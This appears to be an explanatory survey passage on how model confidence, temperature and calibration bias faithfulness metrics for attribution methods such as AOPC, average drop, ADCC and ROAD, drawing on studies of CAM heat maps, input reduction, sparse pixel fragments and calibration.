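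At extremely low temperatures, unless the top answers are tied, comprehensiveness measures only whether removing the features changed the model's answer, not how much evidence they provided.

Metrics computed from the same curve can also move in opposite directions. Take a four-word review in which the words add 1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to the log-odds of "negative", with a total of 2, and an explanation that ranks them correctly. These are the averages over the four removals or additions:

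| Metric | Better when | Original | Logits doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness (AOPC) | higher | 0.280 | 0.304 |
| Deletion area | lower | 0.601 | 0.678 |
| Insertion area | higher | 0.822 | 0.947 |

Comprehensiveness and insertion improve, but deletion gets worse because the sharper model's probability starts higher and stays higher for most of the curve. Comparing with random removal doesn't solve the problem, because the gap between the deletion area and the area for random removal grows from 0.064 to 0.077, which makes the sharper model's explanation look better.

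Confidence therefore biases these metrics, but the direction varies. More confident models often score better, especially when a few features determine the answer. They can score worse when the evidence is redundant, or when the metric is the area under the deletion curve.

### Perfect explanations with unequal scores

Other properties of a model besides its confidence also affect these scores. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) shows this with two linear models that each take four yes-or-no features. Both output 1 when all four features are present. The first model gives the features weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and the second gives them 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. In a linear model the weights are the correct attributions, so explanations that give these weights are perfectly faithful for both models.

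Removing the most important features first lowers the first model's output by 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, an average of 0.75. It lowers the second model's output by 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, an average of 0.90. Sufficiency, which Edin and colleagues compute by removing the least important features first, is 0.50 for the first model and 0.35 for the second. The second model scores better on both metrics only because it relies on fewer features. Edin and colleagues accept that relying on few features may be desirable, but say researchers should measure it separately, with attribution entropy.

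The way a model combines its features also affects explanation scores. The best comprehensiveness that any ranking of the features could achieve was 0.6 for a model built from OR rules, in which either of two features is enough, and 0.925 for one built from AND rules, in which both are necessary. The OR model's maximum is lower because removing one feature has no effect while the other remains, whereas in the AND model removing either feature has the full effect at once.

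Edin and colleagues attribute the unequal scores to the number of features and their interactions, and they did not vary temperature. But temperature can produce interactions of the same kind. Suppose two cues each add 4 to log-odds that start at −2. Removing the first cue lowers the probability by 0.117, and removing the second lowers it by a further 0.762. Doubling the logits changes these drops to 0.018 and 0.964. The cues still add in log-odds, but the probabilities are now much closer to an OR rule, where either cue alone is enough.

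The highest AOPC a model can reach varies widely between trained networks. Edin and colleagues measured it on Yelp reviews of up to 12 words by trying every order of removal. The average maximum was around 0.3 for a RoBERTa model (a variant of BERT) trained on film reviews and around 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp. A score of 0.25 would therefore be close to the maximum for the RoBERTa model but poor for the BERT model.

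Edin and colleagues found eleven studies in leading machine-learning venues that compared AOPC across models. Some of these studies proposed training methods or architectures meant to make models more interpretable. A higher score in such a study could reflect a change in the model's AOPC limits rather than better explanations, though Edin and colleagues don't show that any particular conclusion was wrong.

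Their remedy is to rescale each score by the lowest and highest values that any order of removal could achieve on that model and input:

$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{lowest}}{\text{highest} - \text{lowest}}$$

Both linear models now get 1 for comprehensiveness, as they should. Trying every order is impossible for long texts, so Edin and colleagues use a search that keeps only the most promising partial orders at each step. The search took about a minute for a text of a hundred features, with BERT on a data-centre GPU.

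Normalisation changed which models appeared most faithful. Edin and colleagues compared the models' rankings before and after normalisation using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. For comprehensiveness, the correlation ranged from 0.93 on one set of film reviews to 0.25 on news articles. For sufficiency, it was between 0.43 and 0.72 on the three sets of reviews. Rankings of explanation methods for a given model changed much less, with correlations between 0.81 and 0.99.

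### Does normalisation remove the effect of temperature?

Normalisation only partly removes the effect of confidence. In the four-word review, the best order of removal is the same at every temperature, so a perfect explanation always gets a normalised score of 1. An imperfect explanation's score still changes with temperature, even though its mistake stays the same. If an explanation swaps the two most important words, doubling the logits raises its raw comprehensiveness from 0.258 to 0.286 and its normalised score from 0.828 to 0.880. The normalised score would be about 0.81 at very high temperatures and would approach 1 at very low ones.

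Explanation scores can change with confidence even after normalization, because subtracting one number and dividing by another cancels only a shift or a uniform stretch. Temperature changes probabilities unevenly, compressing differences near 0 and 1 more than those in the middle.

In log-odds, by contrast, doubling the logits doubles every drop. Comprehensiveness looks twice as good and sufficiency twice as bad, so switching to log-odds is no solution by itself. But the lowest and highest possible scores double as well, so normalising drops in log-odds removes the effect completely. The explanation with the swapped words then gets 0.81 at every temperature. (With three or more classes, this works exactly for the logit of the predicted class, but not for the log-odds of that class against all the others combined.)

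An older normalisation has the same weakness when applied to probabilities. Zhao and Aletras use a version, which they credit to Carton and colleagues (2020), that divides the drop by the total drop from erasing the whole input. Suppose erasing everything leaves the model with a probability of 0.5. Removing one of Delaunay's redundant cues then accounts for 9.5% of the total drop in the original model and 0.7% after the log-odds are doubled. Measured in log-odds, the share is 38% in both cases.

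Edin and colleagues consider normalisation unnecessary for comparing explanation methods on a single model, because it rarely changed those rankings. Temperature can still change them. Suppose a model gives log-odds of 2 to each of two reviews. Method A finds all the important words in the first review and none in the second, so removing the words it picks leaves log-odds of 0 and 2. Method B does fairly well on both, leaving log-odds of 0.7 for each. B has the better average comprehensiveness, 0.213 against 0.190. Halving the temperature doubles the logits and puts A ahead, 0.241 to 0.180.

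These are constructed cases, and nobody in this literature seems to have measured how often a realistic change of temperature changes the ranking of methods or models. The question affects current work such as *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues, 2026), which removed up to 16 attention layers from each of five language models and measured comprehensiveness, sufficiency and calibration on eight datasets. Explanation scores and calibration often worsened, sometimes while accuracy stayed stable, and the paper concludes that pruning can make models less interpretable.

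That may be right, but both explanation scores measure unnormalised drops in probability, so a change in confidence could alter them and the calibration error at once, even if the attributions were as accurate as before. Adjusting each pruned model's temperature to match the original's average confidence, then repeating the measurements, would help to distinguish between the two possibilities.

### Attributions for saturated models

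Saturation can distort an explanation as well as change its score, because many attribution methods remove words and record how the probability changes. Delaunay studied this in typed decision models, which read a text and a question with a fixed list of answers, then return a probability for each answer without writing any text. Their top probability is often above 0.95.

One of Delaunay's examples is an invented emergency-department note about a man with sudden facial droop and slurred speech. A model called Tev1-4B gives a probability of 0.987 that he needs immediate care. The note also contains irrelevant details, such as his reading glasses, and a distracting remark that he came by ambulance because a relative insisted.

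The simplest attribution method, leave-one-out, deletes one word at a time. No deletion lowers the probability by 0.01 or more, because the remaining stroke symptoms are enough to support the answer. The five highest-ranked words are "minutes", "droop", "glasses", "arrived" and "insistence", and only "droop" names a symptom.

Taking log-odds would not improve that ranking. Every deletion starts from the same probability, so the word that causes the largest fall in probability also causes the largest fall in log-odds. Removing several words at once does help, because the redundant symptoms sometimes disappear together. LIME does this by deleting random sets of words and fitting a linear model to the results. KernelSHAP also deletes sets of words, but weights them so that each word's score estimates its average effect across all possible combinations of the other words.

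Delaunay ran KernelSHAP on both probabilities and log-odds, using the same deletions. The log-odds version ranked "droop", "slurred" and "sudden" first. The probability version ranked "ambulance" second and "droop" fifth. But LIME also used probabilities and had the same top three words as the log-odds version, so the example supports removing words in groups more than it supports using log-odds.

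The wider results on natural text show no consistent advantage for log-odds either. Delaunay used 100 inputs, of which 60 were questions about whether one sentence follows from another and 40 were emergency notes. On all six decision models tested, the probability version scored 0.001 to 0.014 higher on comprehensiveness measured in probability. The log-odds version scored about 1% higher when comprehensiveness was measured in log-odds. Each version did best on the scale it was built for, but neither difference was statistically significant. On Qwen3.5-4B, an ordinary language model, the probability version led on both scales.

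Results from the smallest Tev1 model suggest that the effect of log-odds depends on whether the model is saturated. On yes-or-no questions about the emergency notes, where the model was saturated, log-odds improved the deletion area from 0.211 to 0.180. The model was not saturated on yes-or-no questions about the sentence pairs, and there log-odds worsened the deletion area from 0.359 to 0.455 and lowered comprehensiveness from 0.563 to 0.497.

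Log-odds magnify differences between probabilities near 0 as well as near 1. A fall from 0.001 to 0.0001 is about as large in log-odds as a rise from 0.5 to 0.91, so tiny fluctuations in probability on nearly empty texts can strongly influence the attributions. Delaunay limits this by treating any probability below 0.0001 as 0.0001, but the influence remains considerable.

### Rules with known answers

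On natural text, nobody knows for certain which words the model used, so Delaunay also planted rules in questions. For example, a question might contain the rule that any note with the code word "saffron" should be classified as an emergency, and a note that describes a minor sunburn but includes that word. Other rules required either of two words, any of three, or both of two. Some cases differed only in capital letters, and some included a decoy such as "satin" alongside the trigger "velvet".

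There were 300 cases, 50 of each kind. Models with at least three billion parameters usually followed the rules, while the two smaller ones often did not. Delaunay computed attributions only for cases in which the model had obeyed the rule. The table shows the share of the top-ranked words that were real triggers, counting as many words as the rule had triggers and pooling six decision models:

| Rule | Leave-one-out | LIME | KernelSHAP, probability | KernelSHAP, log-odds |
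|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trigger | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| One trigger, different case | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Either of two | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Any of three | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Both of two | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| One trigger plus a decoy | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

Leave-one-out and LIME did badly on redundant triggers, where saturation was severe. On Tev1-4B, for instance, 94% of the results for these rules had a probability above 0.95. KernelSHAP found nearly all the triggers on both the probability and log-odds scales. The advantage of log-odds in the decoy cases was not statistically significant.

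The same experiment confirms that equally accurate explanations of trained models can get unequal scores. KernelSHAP on probabilities found about 97% of the triggers both for single-trigger rules and for rules with three alternatives. Its comprehensiveness was 0.827 for the first and 0.591 for the second, because removing one or two of the three alternatives leaves the rule satisfied. Measuring in log-odds hardly helps, because the redundancy is part of the rule itself. The average drop was 7.19 for the first and 5.23 for the second, which is nearly the same proportion.

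Log-odds made a clear difference only when Delaunay looked at pairs of words. Scores for single words can't distinguish "either" from "both", since the two triggers get equal credit in each case. An interaction score can. In its simplest form, it compares the model's output $v$ with both words, each word alone, and neither:

$$I = v(a,b) - v(a) - v(b) + v(\text{neither})$$

If either word is enough, the outputs might be 0.99, 0.97, 0.97 and 0.02, which gives a score of −0.93. If both are necessary, they might be 0.97, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.01, which gives 0.94. A negative score therefore indicates that the words are redundant, and a positive one that they work together.

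Delaunay calculated a fuller version, averaged over different surrounding words, for the five top-ranked words in each note. A result counted as correct if it identified both the right words and the right kind of rule:

| Rule | Probability | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two | 0.877 | 0.975 |
| Any of three | 0.825 | 0.963 |
| Both of two | 1.000 | 0.911 |

With redundant triggers, the probabilities were so close to 1 that the real pair was hard to distinguish from pairs of ordinary words. With conjunctive triggers, most outputs were close to 0, where log-odds magnify noise. All three differences were statistically significant, but the first two rows are based on only 14 and 9 distinct notes. Qwen3.5-4B was just as saturated on the redundant rules, but log-odds didn't help there, so saturation can't fully explain the differences.

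A user who doesn't know the rule can't tell in advance which scale to use. Delaunay suggests first finding the candidate words with KernelSHAP, then calculating the four-term score for each pair of them with the rest of the note removed. The score's sign was correct in 98% to 100% of cases on either scale. The user can then examine redundant pairs in log-odds and conjunctive pairs in probability.

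Delaunay also tested whether these explanations help other models predict the answers of the smallest Tev1 model. Four models tried this on 55 notes without seeing the rules. Scores for single words gave little or no help. Adding the signs of the interactions raised Gemma4-31B's accuracy from 80% to 98% with either probabilities or log-odds. Nimble-9B rose from 75% to 91% with probabilities and 96% with log-odds, while the other two models improved by at most two points. Most of the benefit came from learning whether the words were alternatives or joint requirements, and the choice between probabilities and log-odds mattered much less.

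## Can a useless explanation score well because the model stays confident?

An explanation passes a sufficiency test if the model stays confident when given only the selected features. An uninformative explanation can pass because it selects nearly the whole input or because the model happens to be confident on a meaningless fragment. Research on image heat maps shows how easily an explanation can pass by selecting nearly everything.

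### Average drop and increase in confidence

Many heat maps for image classifiers come from class activation mapping (CAM). A layer of the network produces hundreds of small grids, each showing where some pattern appears in the image. A CAM method gives each grid a weight, adds the weighted grids together and stretches the result over the image, usually with values scaled from 0 to 1. Grad-CAM, the best-known method, bases each weight on how sensitive the class score is, on average, to changes in that grid's values.

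Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM++*, changed the weighting so that the map covers more of each object. They also wanted a test of faithfulness that didn't rely on human judgment or on boxes drawn around objects, since neither has to match what drove the network's decision. They multiplied each image by its map, which darkens the regions that the map treats as unimportant. Then they compared the network's confidence in its original answer on the full image, $Y_i$, with its confidence on the masked image, $O_i$:

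$$\text{average drop} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\max(0,\,Y_i-O_i)}{Y_i}, \qquad \text{increase in confidence} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[O_i>Y_i]$$

If confidence falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the drop for that image is 50%. Average drop is sufficiency divided by the starting confidence, except that a rise counts as zero. The second metric is the percentage of images on which confidence rises. Chattopadhyay and colleagues took a rise as a good sign because an object's surroundings can interfere with the network's prediction, and a map that hides them should raise its confidence.

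They tested both methods on a network called VGG-16, using two standard collections of photographs:

| | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, average drop (lower is better) | 46.6 | 36.8 |
| ImageNet, increase in confidence (higher is better) | 13.4 | 17.1 |
| PASCAL VOC, average drop | 28.5 | 19.5 |
| PASCAL VOC, increase in confidence | 21.4 | 19.0 |

The Grad-CAM++ paper concluded that Grad-CAM++ was more faithful than Grad-CAM, although Grad-CAM did better on one of the four comparisons. Thirteen people with no knowledge of deep learning also compared the two methods' maps for 250 images. Grad-CAM++ got 44% of the votes, Grad-CAM got 22%, and the rest went to "same". But the participants chose the map that best described the object in the image, so their votes measure plausibility.

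### A map that carries no information

Average drop has an obvious weakness, which is that a map can keep the network confident by hiding very little. Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, demonstrated this with a deliberately useless method called Fake-CAM. Its map is 1 everywhere except for the top-left pixel, which is 0. The map is the same for every image, network and class, so nobody could learn anything from it about a prediction. These are some of their results for VGG-16 on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images:

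| | Average drop | Increase in confidence | Deletion area (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 66.4 | 5.9 | 11.1 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 32.9 | 20.1 | 8.8 |
| Score-CAM | 26.1 | 24.8 | 9.5 |
| Fake-CAM | 0.15 | 45.5 | 32.9 |

Fake-CAM had the best average drop on all six networks that Poppi and colleagues tested, always below 0.4%. Its increase in confidence was between 42% and 48%. Blacking out one corner pixel probably raises the confidence almost as often as it lowers it, and the metric counts a rise of 0.0001 the same as a rise of 0.5. Poppi and colleagues write that Fake-CAM beat the real methods on this metric too, but Score-CAM did better on two of the six networks. Fake-CAM scores badly on deletion because its map gives no useful order in which to remove the pixels.

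The same weakness may have helped Grad-CAM++, since some of its advantage in average drop could come simply from leaving more of the image visible. Its maps had an average value of 0.26 on VGG-16, compared with 0.16 for Grad-CAM, and 0.44 on ResNet-50, compared with 0.22.

Scores for the same method also vary widely between papers, so an average drop copied from another paper is a poor baseline. Grad-CAM's average drop on ImageNet with VGG-16 was 46.6 for Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 66.4 for Poppi and colleagues, and 14.2 for Zhang, Torres and colleagues (2023) in *Opti-CAM*.

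Zhang and colleagues tried to fix the metrics by adding a third, average gain, which measures how much confidence rises. *JAFAR* (2025), which enlarges a network's coarse internal features and is tested partly on heat maps, describes average gain as the rise in confidence divided by the largest rise possible. A rise from 0.8 to 0.9 is therefore a gain of 50%. Fake-CAM scores only 1.6% on ResNet-50 because it raises confidence very little.

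Average gain rules out Fake-CAM, but it rewards explanations even more for making the model confident. Zhang and colleagues' own method, Opti-CAM, chooses the weights for each image to maximise the network's score on the masked image, which is close to optimising average gain itself. On ResNet-50, Opti-CAM had an average gain of 68.8%, compared with 17.6% for Grad-CAM, and raised the model's confidence on 92.8% of images. It scored below Grad-CAM on insertion (62.0 against 66.3), which it doesn't optimise, although Zhang and colleagues object that insertion and deletion favour small, compact maps.

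Zhang and colleagues also used the human-drawn box around each object as the map. With VGG-16, showing only the contents of the box lowered confidence by 67% on average, while showing only the background lowered it by 44%. By this metric, then, the background explains the predictions better than the object. They infer that networks rely on context as well as the object. But the sharp edges of a box may also confuse a network, so the comparison doesn't show how much it normally relies on either.

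### ADCC and the maps that get around it

Poppi and colleagues' repair was to combine average drop with two other properties. Complexity is the average value of the map, so it is 1 for a map that highlights everything. Coherency measures whether the method gives the same map again when it receives the masked image. It is the correlation between the two maps, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The combined score, ADCC, is the harmonic mean of the three, with complexity and average drop subtracted from 1 so that higher is always better:

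$$\text{ADCC} = 3\left(\frac{1}{\text{coherency}} + \frac{1}{1-\text{complexity}} + \frac{1}{1-\text{average drop}}\right)^{-1}$$

ADCC is the harmonic mean of coherency, one minus complexity, and one minus average drop, so it is close to zero if any of the three is. Fake-CAM has perfect coherency and almost no drop, but its complexity is nearly 1, so its ADCC is 0.0001. On VGG-16, Score-CAM has a coherency of 0.938, a complexity of 0.203 and an average drop of 0.261, which gives an ADCC of 0.817.

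Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) found that ADCC has its own loophole in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*. Their HalfCAM gives every pixel 0.5 except two, which get 0 and 1. It halves the brightness of the image without hiding anything. On 1,000 ImageNet images and four networks, its average drop and ADCC were comparable to those of real methods.

The formula shows why. HalfCAM is the same for every image, so its coherency is 1, and its complexity is 0.5. If halving the brightness costs the network 10% of its confidence, then

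$$\text{ADCC} = \frac{3}{1 + 2 + 1/0.9} \approx 0.73$$

In Poppi and colleagues' tests on VGG-16, Grad-CAM scored 0.54 and Grad-CAM++ scored 0.76. A uniform map with a value of 0.3 everywhere would score 0.875 if the network lost no confidence, which is higher than any real method scored in those tests. A uniform map's score therefore depends mostly on how confident the network stays when the picture is dimmed.

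Domeniconi and colleagues propose replacing average drop with ROAD, an existing metric that depends on how the explanation map ranks the pixels. ROAD removes 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the pixels, once starting with the most important and once with the least important, and fills the gaps to blend with their surroundings. The score is the average difference in the model's confidence between the two versions. A uniform map ranks almost all pixels equally, so the model's confidence falls by about the same amount in both versions and the difference is close to zero. The resulting combined metric, ARCC, gave low scores to HalfCAM, Fake-CAM and a map of random values.

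ARCC retains coherency and complexity because ROAD depends only on the order of a map's values. Raising every value in one map to the power of 1/8 made nearly the whole map bright but preserved that order, so ROAD stayed at 0.71 while ARCC fell from 0.83 to 0.63.

The researchers also checked the metrics against known answers. They placed filled or empty circles, squares and triangles on crowded backgrounds from *Where's Waldo?* and trained networks to name the shape. The backgrounds had nothing to do with the shape, and the networks were about 99% accurate, so a correct map should highlight only the shape. They scored ten explanation methods on four networks and measured how strongly each metric correlated with the similarity between a method's maps and the true shapes. ARCC had the highest correlation, and average drop had the lowest. Average drop also came last on a second artificial data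 set, where ARCC and ROAD were about equal.

This is good evidence against average drop, but the ground truth is less certain than it looks. A network could recognise a triangle from one corner, and a faithful map would then match the full shape poorly. ARCC still includes probability differences, so the model's temperature can affect it.

Researchers differ on whether to use average drop and increase in confidence. Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026), in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, reviewed 57 papers on these methods and list both metrics as widely used. Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Fusion CAM*, report neither because of Zhang and colleagues' criticism. A simple precaution is to publish the scores of trivial maps next to those of real methods. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) argues that the comparison should be with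 the best trivial map, since beating a random one is too easy.

### Models that are confident on fragments

Penalising large maps doesn't help if the model is also confident on tiny, meaningless inputs. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) found many such inputs using input reduction, which repeatedly removes the least important word and recalculates the importance of the rest, as long as the model's answer stays the same. A wider search over several possible removals finds even shorter inputs.

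In one example, a model reads a passage about Nikola Tesla, who used John Jacob Astor's money to fund his Colorado Springs experiments. When asked "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", the model answers correctly with a confidence of 0.78. Input reduction shortens the question to the word "did", and the model gives the same answer with a confidence of 0.91.

As an explanation, "did" has a sufficiency of 0.78 − 0.91 = −0.13, which is better than the full question's score of zero. Its average drop is zero, it counts as an increase in confidence, and its average gain is 59%. It is also as short as an explanation can be. Sufficiency compares two outputs of the same model, so the score doesn't reflect that the fragment means nothing to a person. Comprehensiveness might give a worse score, because the words that remain after reduction are often not the ones that matter most when deleted individually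 from the full question.

Feng and colleagues applied the procedure to three tasks: answering questions about a passage, answering questions about an image, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They shortened only the question or the second sentence, to about two words on average. They then gave full and reduced versions of 200 examples per task to separate groups of crowd workers. The model had answered all of these examples correctly, and it gave the same answers to the reduced versions. The last column shows people's accuracy on reduced inputs from a retrained model:

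| Human accuracy (%) | Full input | Reduced input | Reduced input after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage (F1) | 80.6 | 31.7 | 51.6 |
| Questions about an image | 76.1 | 40.6 | 51.9 |
| Sentence follows | 76.4 | 27.7 | 32.4 |
| Sentence contradicts | 76.2 | 60.6 | 63.9 |
| Neither | 55.4 | 52.7 | 50.5 |

Accuracy hardly changed for "neither", perhaps because that is a natural guess when a sentence contains too little information. When workers had to choose between a reduced input and the original input randomly cut to the same length, they were split fairly evenly.

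Feng and colleagues argue that models are overconfident on unfamiliar inputs because ordinary training never teaches them to be unsure when a question makes no sense. In another example, a model is asked where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl, and the passage names two teams. The first word removed is "Broncos", which leaves the question unanswerable, but the model's confidence stays at about 0.9.

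To correct this, they fine-tuned the models to be uncertain on the reduced inputs. The training objective rewards high probability for the right answer $y$ on normal inputs $x$, and high entropy $H$ on reduced inputs $\tilde{x}$:

$$\sum_{(x,y)} \log f(y \mid x) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\tilde{x}} H\big(f(\cdot \mid \tilde{x})\big)$$

Accuracy on normal inputs changed by less than one percentage point. Reduced questions about passages grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words on average, and the question about Tesla now stopped at "spend Astor money on?", where the model's confidence was 0.52. People did better on the new reduced inputs in every category except "neither". Longer fragments contain more information, but workers also preferred the new reduced inputs to random fragments of the same length more often than before, except on the image questions, where the preference barely changed. Fine-tuning on randomly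 shortened inputs didn't make the reduced inputs longer.

By this test, the models became easier to interpret when their predictive entropy rose on inputs that warranted uncertainty. A measure that always rewards low entropy would penalise that change. Temperature scaling would not have had the same effect because, as Feng and colleagues point out, it can align average confidence with accuracy and still leave the model overconfident on inputs like these.

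### Fifty pixels are enough

Image classifiers behave similarly. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) looked for sufficient input subsets, the smallest sets of pixels that keep a network's confidence above a chosen threshold when an average value replaces all the others. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, networks needed on average less than 5% of the pixels, or about 50, to reach a confidence of 0.99. Most of the resulting images look like scattered dots.

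Carter and colleagues then kept exactly 5% of the pixels in every test image. The table gives the accuracy of three networks that they had trained on full images:

| Accuracy (%) | Full images | Selected 5% | Random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 10.0 |
| ResNet18 | 95.2 | 94.8 | 10.1 |
| VGG16 | 93.7 | 93.3 | 10.0 |

All three networks were slightly more confident on the selected pixels than on the full images, by 0.012 to 0.035 on average. The average sufficiency was therefore negative, as it was for "did". Four people who tried to classify 100 of these pixel selections got 19.2% right, where guessing would give 10%. People classify about 94% of the full images correctly.

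Carter and colleagues tested whether the selected pixels contain real evidence or the networks are just overconfident on strange inputs. They trained new networks on only the selected 5% of pixels, and these networks reached 92% to 95% accuracy on the selected pixels of new images. They conclude that the fragments contain genuine statistical patterns. But the first network chose the pixels after processing the whole image, so the choice of pixels may itself reveal the class. Their control avoids this problem by training and testing networks on a random 5% of pixels. These networks reached 50% to 54%, so sparse pixels do contain a lot of information that people can't use, though this doesn't account for the full 92% to 95%.

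As in the search for counterfactuals, an overconfident network reaches the 0.99 threshold more easily, so it would score better on a measure that rewards small sufficient fragments. Carter and colleagues avoid comparing networks for this reason. Within a single network, the fragments were smaller for wrongly classified images than for correctly classified ones. Confidence can't explain this difference, because the network was less confident on the wrongly classified images, which should have made their fragments larger.

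Averaging several networks gave larger fragments, and so did randomly blanking out a fifth of the pixels in training and testing. Blanking out pixels lowered ResNet20's accuracy from 92.5% to 91.0% but raised its accuracy on blurred or otherwise corrupted images from 69.4% to 75.5%.

### Can a meaningless fragment be a faithful explanation?

Carter and colleagues argue that it can. If a network bases its answer on scattered pixels, a faithful explanation should show scattered pixels, and a method that highlights the whole object would mislead people into thinking that the network works as they intended. On ImageNet, for example, the fragments for a traffic light consisted of pixels in the sky, and those for a giant panda included bamboo. Someone about to install the network in a car would want to know that it can identify a traffic light from the sky alone.

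By this argument, the fragments are very different from Fake-CAM, which produces the same map for every model, because each fragment reveals something about one particular network. When Carter and colleagues gave the fragments from one ResNet18 to another that differed only in its random starting point, accuracy fell from 94.8% to 25.8%. Average drop can give excellent scores to both Fake-CAM and the fragments, so it doesn't distinguish a map that contains no information about the model from a fragment that reveals a real flaw.

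But a fragment that is enough to produce an answer may not be what produced it originally. An image can contain many separate fragments that are each enough, and Carter and colleagues' two search algorithms found different ones on CIFAR-10. The network may also process a nearly blank image differently from a full one. Researchers also need to measure comprehensiveness to check whether the fragment mattered in the full image.

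Even a perfectly faithful fragment may not help people predict the model. Both human experiments used inputs that the model had classified correctly, so the participants' accuracy is also a rough measure of simulatability, or how well people can predict the model's answers. It is only rough because nobody had told the participants how the model behaves. By that measure, people shown fragments that kept a network at least as confident as before predicted its answer only 19.2% of the time.

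An explanation can also look wrong and still be easy to use. Domeniconi and colleagues imagine a tumour classifier trained on X-rays where every image with a tumour also has a small cross at the bottom. The classifier learns to detect the cross. A doctor would probably reject a map that highlighted it, because the cross has nothing to do with tumours. But a doctor who understood the map could predict the classifier's answers by checking for the cross, whereas nobody could predict them from 50 scattered pixels.

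## Does calibrating a model give better explanations?

Feng and colleagues had to retrain their models to make them less confident on meaningless fragments. Calibrating an already trained model takes much less computation, and it can also change the explanations, since many methods calculate their scores from the model's probabilities. It is harder to tell whether the new explanations are better, because the usual tests depend on the same probabilities.

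### Heat maps before and after calibration

Scafarto, Posocco and Bonnefoy (2022), in *Calibrate to Interpret*, compared heat maps for five image classifiers before and after calibration. They used temperature scaling and Dirichlet calibration, which replaces the single temperature with a matrix of weights and an offset for each class. Unlike temperature scaling, Dirichlet calibration can change the model's answer. Both greatly reduced the expected calibration error (ECE):

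| Network and images | Accuracy | ECE before | After temperature scaling | After Dirichlet calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, food | 44.7% | 20.0% | 3.0% | 6.3% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | 68.1% | 20.0% | 4.4% | 4.8% |
| ResNet32, CIFAR-100 | 63.7% | 14.8% | 4.6% | 3.2% |
| ResNet50, food | 81.7% | 8.0% | 3.2% | 4.6% |
| EfficientNet-B0, birds | 79.8% | 7.1% | 2.3% | 0.9% |

The maps came from four methods. Two, Sensitivity and Integrated Gradients, calculate how strongly each pixel affects the probability of the predicted class. The other two treat the network as a black box. RISE hides random parts of the image 4,000 times and averages the masks, giving more weight to those that leave the probability high. Meaningful Perturbation (MP) searches for a small, smooth region whose removal lowers the probability as much as possible.

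Calibration changed the RISE and MP maps most. To test faithfulness, Scafarto and colleagues blurred pixels in order of importance and measured the area under the deletion curve. MP and RISE had the best scores before calibration and improved the most after it, while the gradient methods changed little. The researchers also measured the share of images on which a map beat random deletion. Calibration raised this share in every combination of model and method except one.

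To measure visual coherence, they divided each map into highlighted and unhighlighted pixels and calculated its total variation, which is roughly the length of the border between the two. Calibration reduced total variation about tenfold for MP. They tested stability on 150 images, each with 40 slightly noisy copies. After calibration, MP's maps were much steadier, but those of most other methods were no steadier than before.

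In early experiments, calibration made little difference to three more methods, including Grad-CAM, and Scafarto and colleagues left them out of the paper. Their advice to calibrate a model before interpreting it therefore rests mainly on two of seven methods.

### Better maps or better scores?

An uncalibrated model usually starts with higher confidence, so Scafarto and colleagues divided each deletion curve by its starting value. That division doesn't remove the effect of temperature. If deleting the top pixels lowers a two-class model's unscaled log-odds from 4 to 2, the probability falls to 90% of its starting value at a temperature of 1, to 83% at 2, and to 90% at 8. The same map therefore scores best at a moderate temperature.

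Scafarto and colleagues checked the normalisation by applying the same random maps to both versions of each model, and the curves were similar. But temperature may affect random deletion differently from deletion of the most important pixels. Scoring the old and new maps on the same model would be more convincing.

Their best evidence comes from testing MP on two networks at a range of fixed temperatures. The deletion area was smallest at the temperature that calibrated the network. The arithmetic above suggests there should be a minimum somewhere, but doesn't explain why it falls at that temperature.

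MP may also have improved simply because calibration made its penalties matter less. The method weighs the drop in probability against fixed penalties for large or ragged regions. If a temperature of 3.3 lowers a two-class model's confidence from 0.99 to 0.80, a small change in the evidence moves the probability about five times as much, which has the same effect as reducing the penalties' weights. Scafarto and colleagues did not tune MP's optimisation settings, and they note that MP tends to produce artefacts without careful tuning, so calibration may have partly made up for the lack of tuning.

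Temperature scaling cannot improve the explanations that some methods produce. In a two-class model, it multiplies every pixel's gradient by the same number, and rescaling the gradient map to run from 0 to 1 cancels this out. LIME and Shapley values (the averages that KernelSHAP estimates) behave similarly if they use log-odds, because one temperature rescales all the scores equally.

Calibration also affects the probabilities in an explanation. LIME's weights add up to an estimate of the model's probability, so they can be misleading if that probability is wrong. On 25 two-class tabular data sets, calibrating random forests and boosted trees before running LIME made LIME's estimates better calibrated. But any surrogate that closely approximates a calibrated model should also be well calibrated, so this result is not evidence that the weights identify the right features.

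### How miscalibration can hide a useful feature

LIME, KernelSHAP and RISE all query the model on inputs with missing features, and a model that is calibrated on complete inputs may be badly calibrated on these. Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, work out what this does to estimates of a feature's importance. They define the predictive power of a set of features $S$ as the amount by which the model's average cross-entropy loss falls when it sees $S$ rather than nothing:

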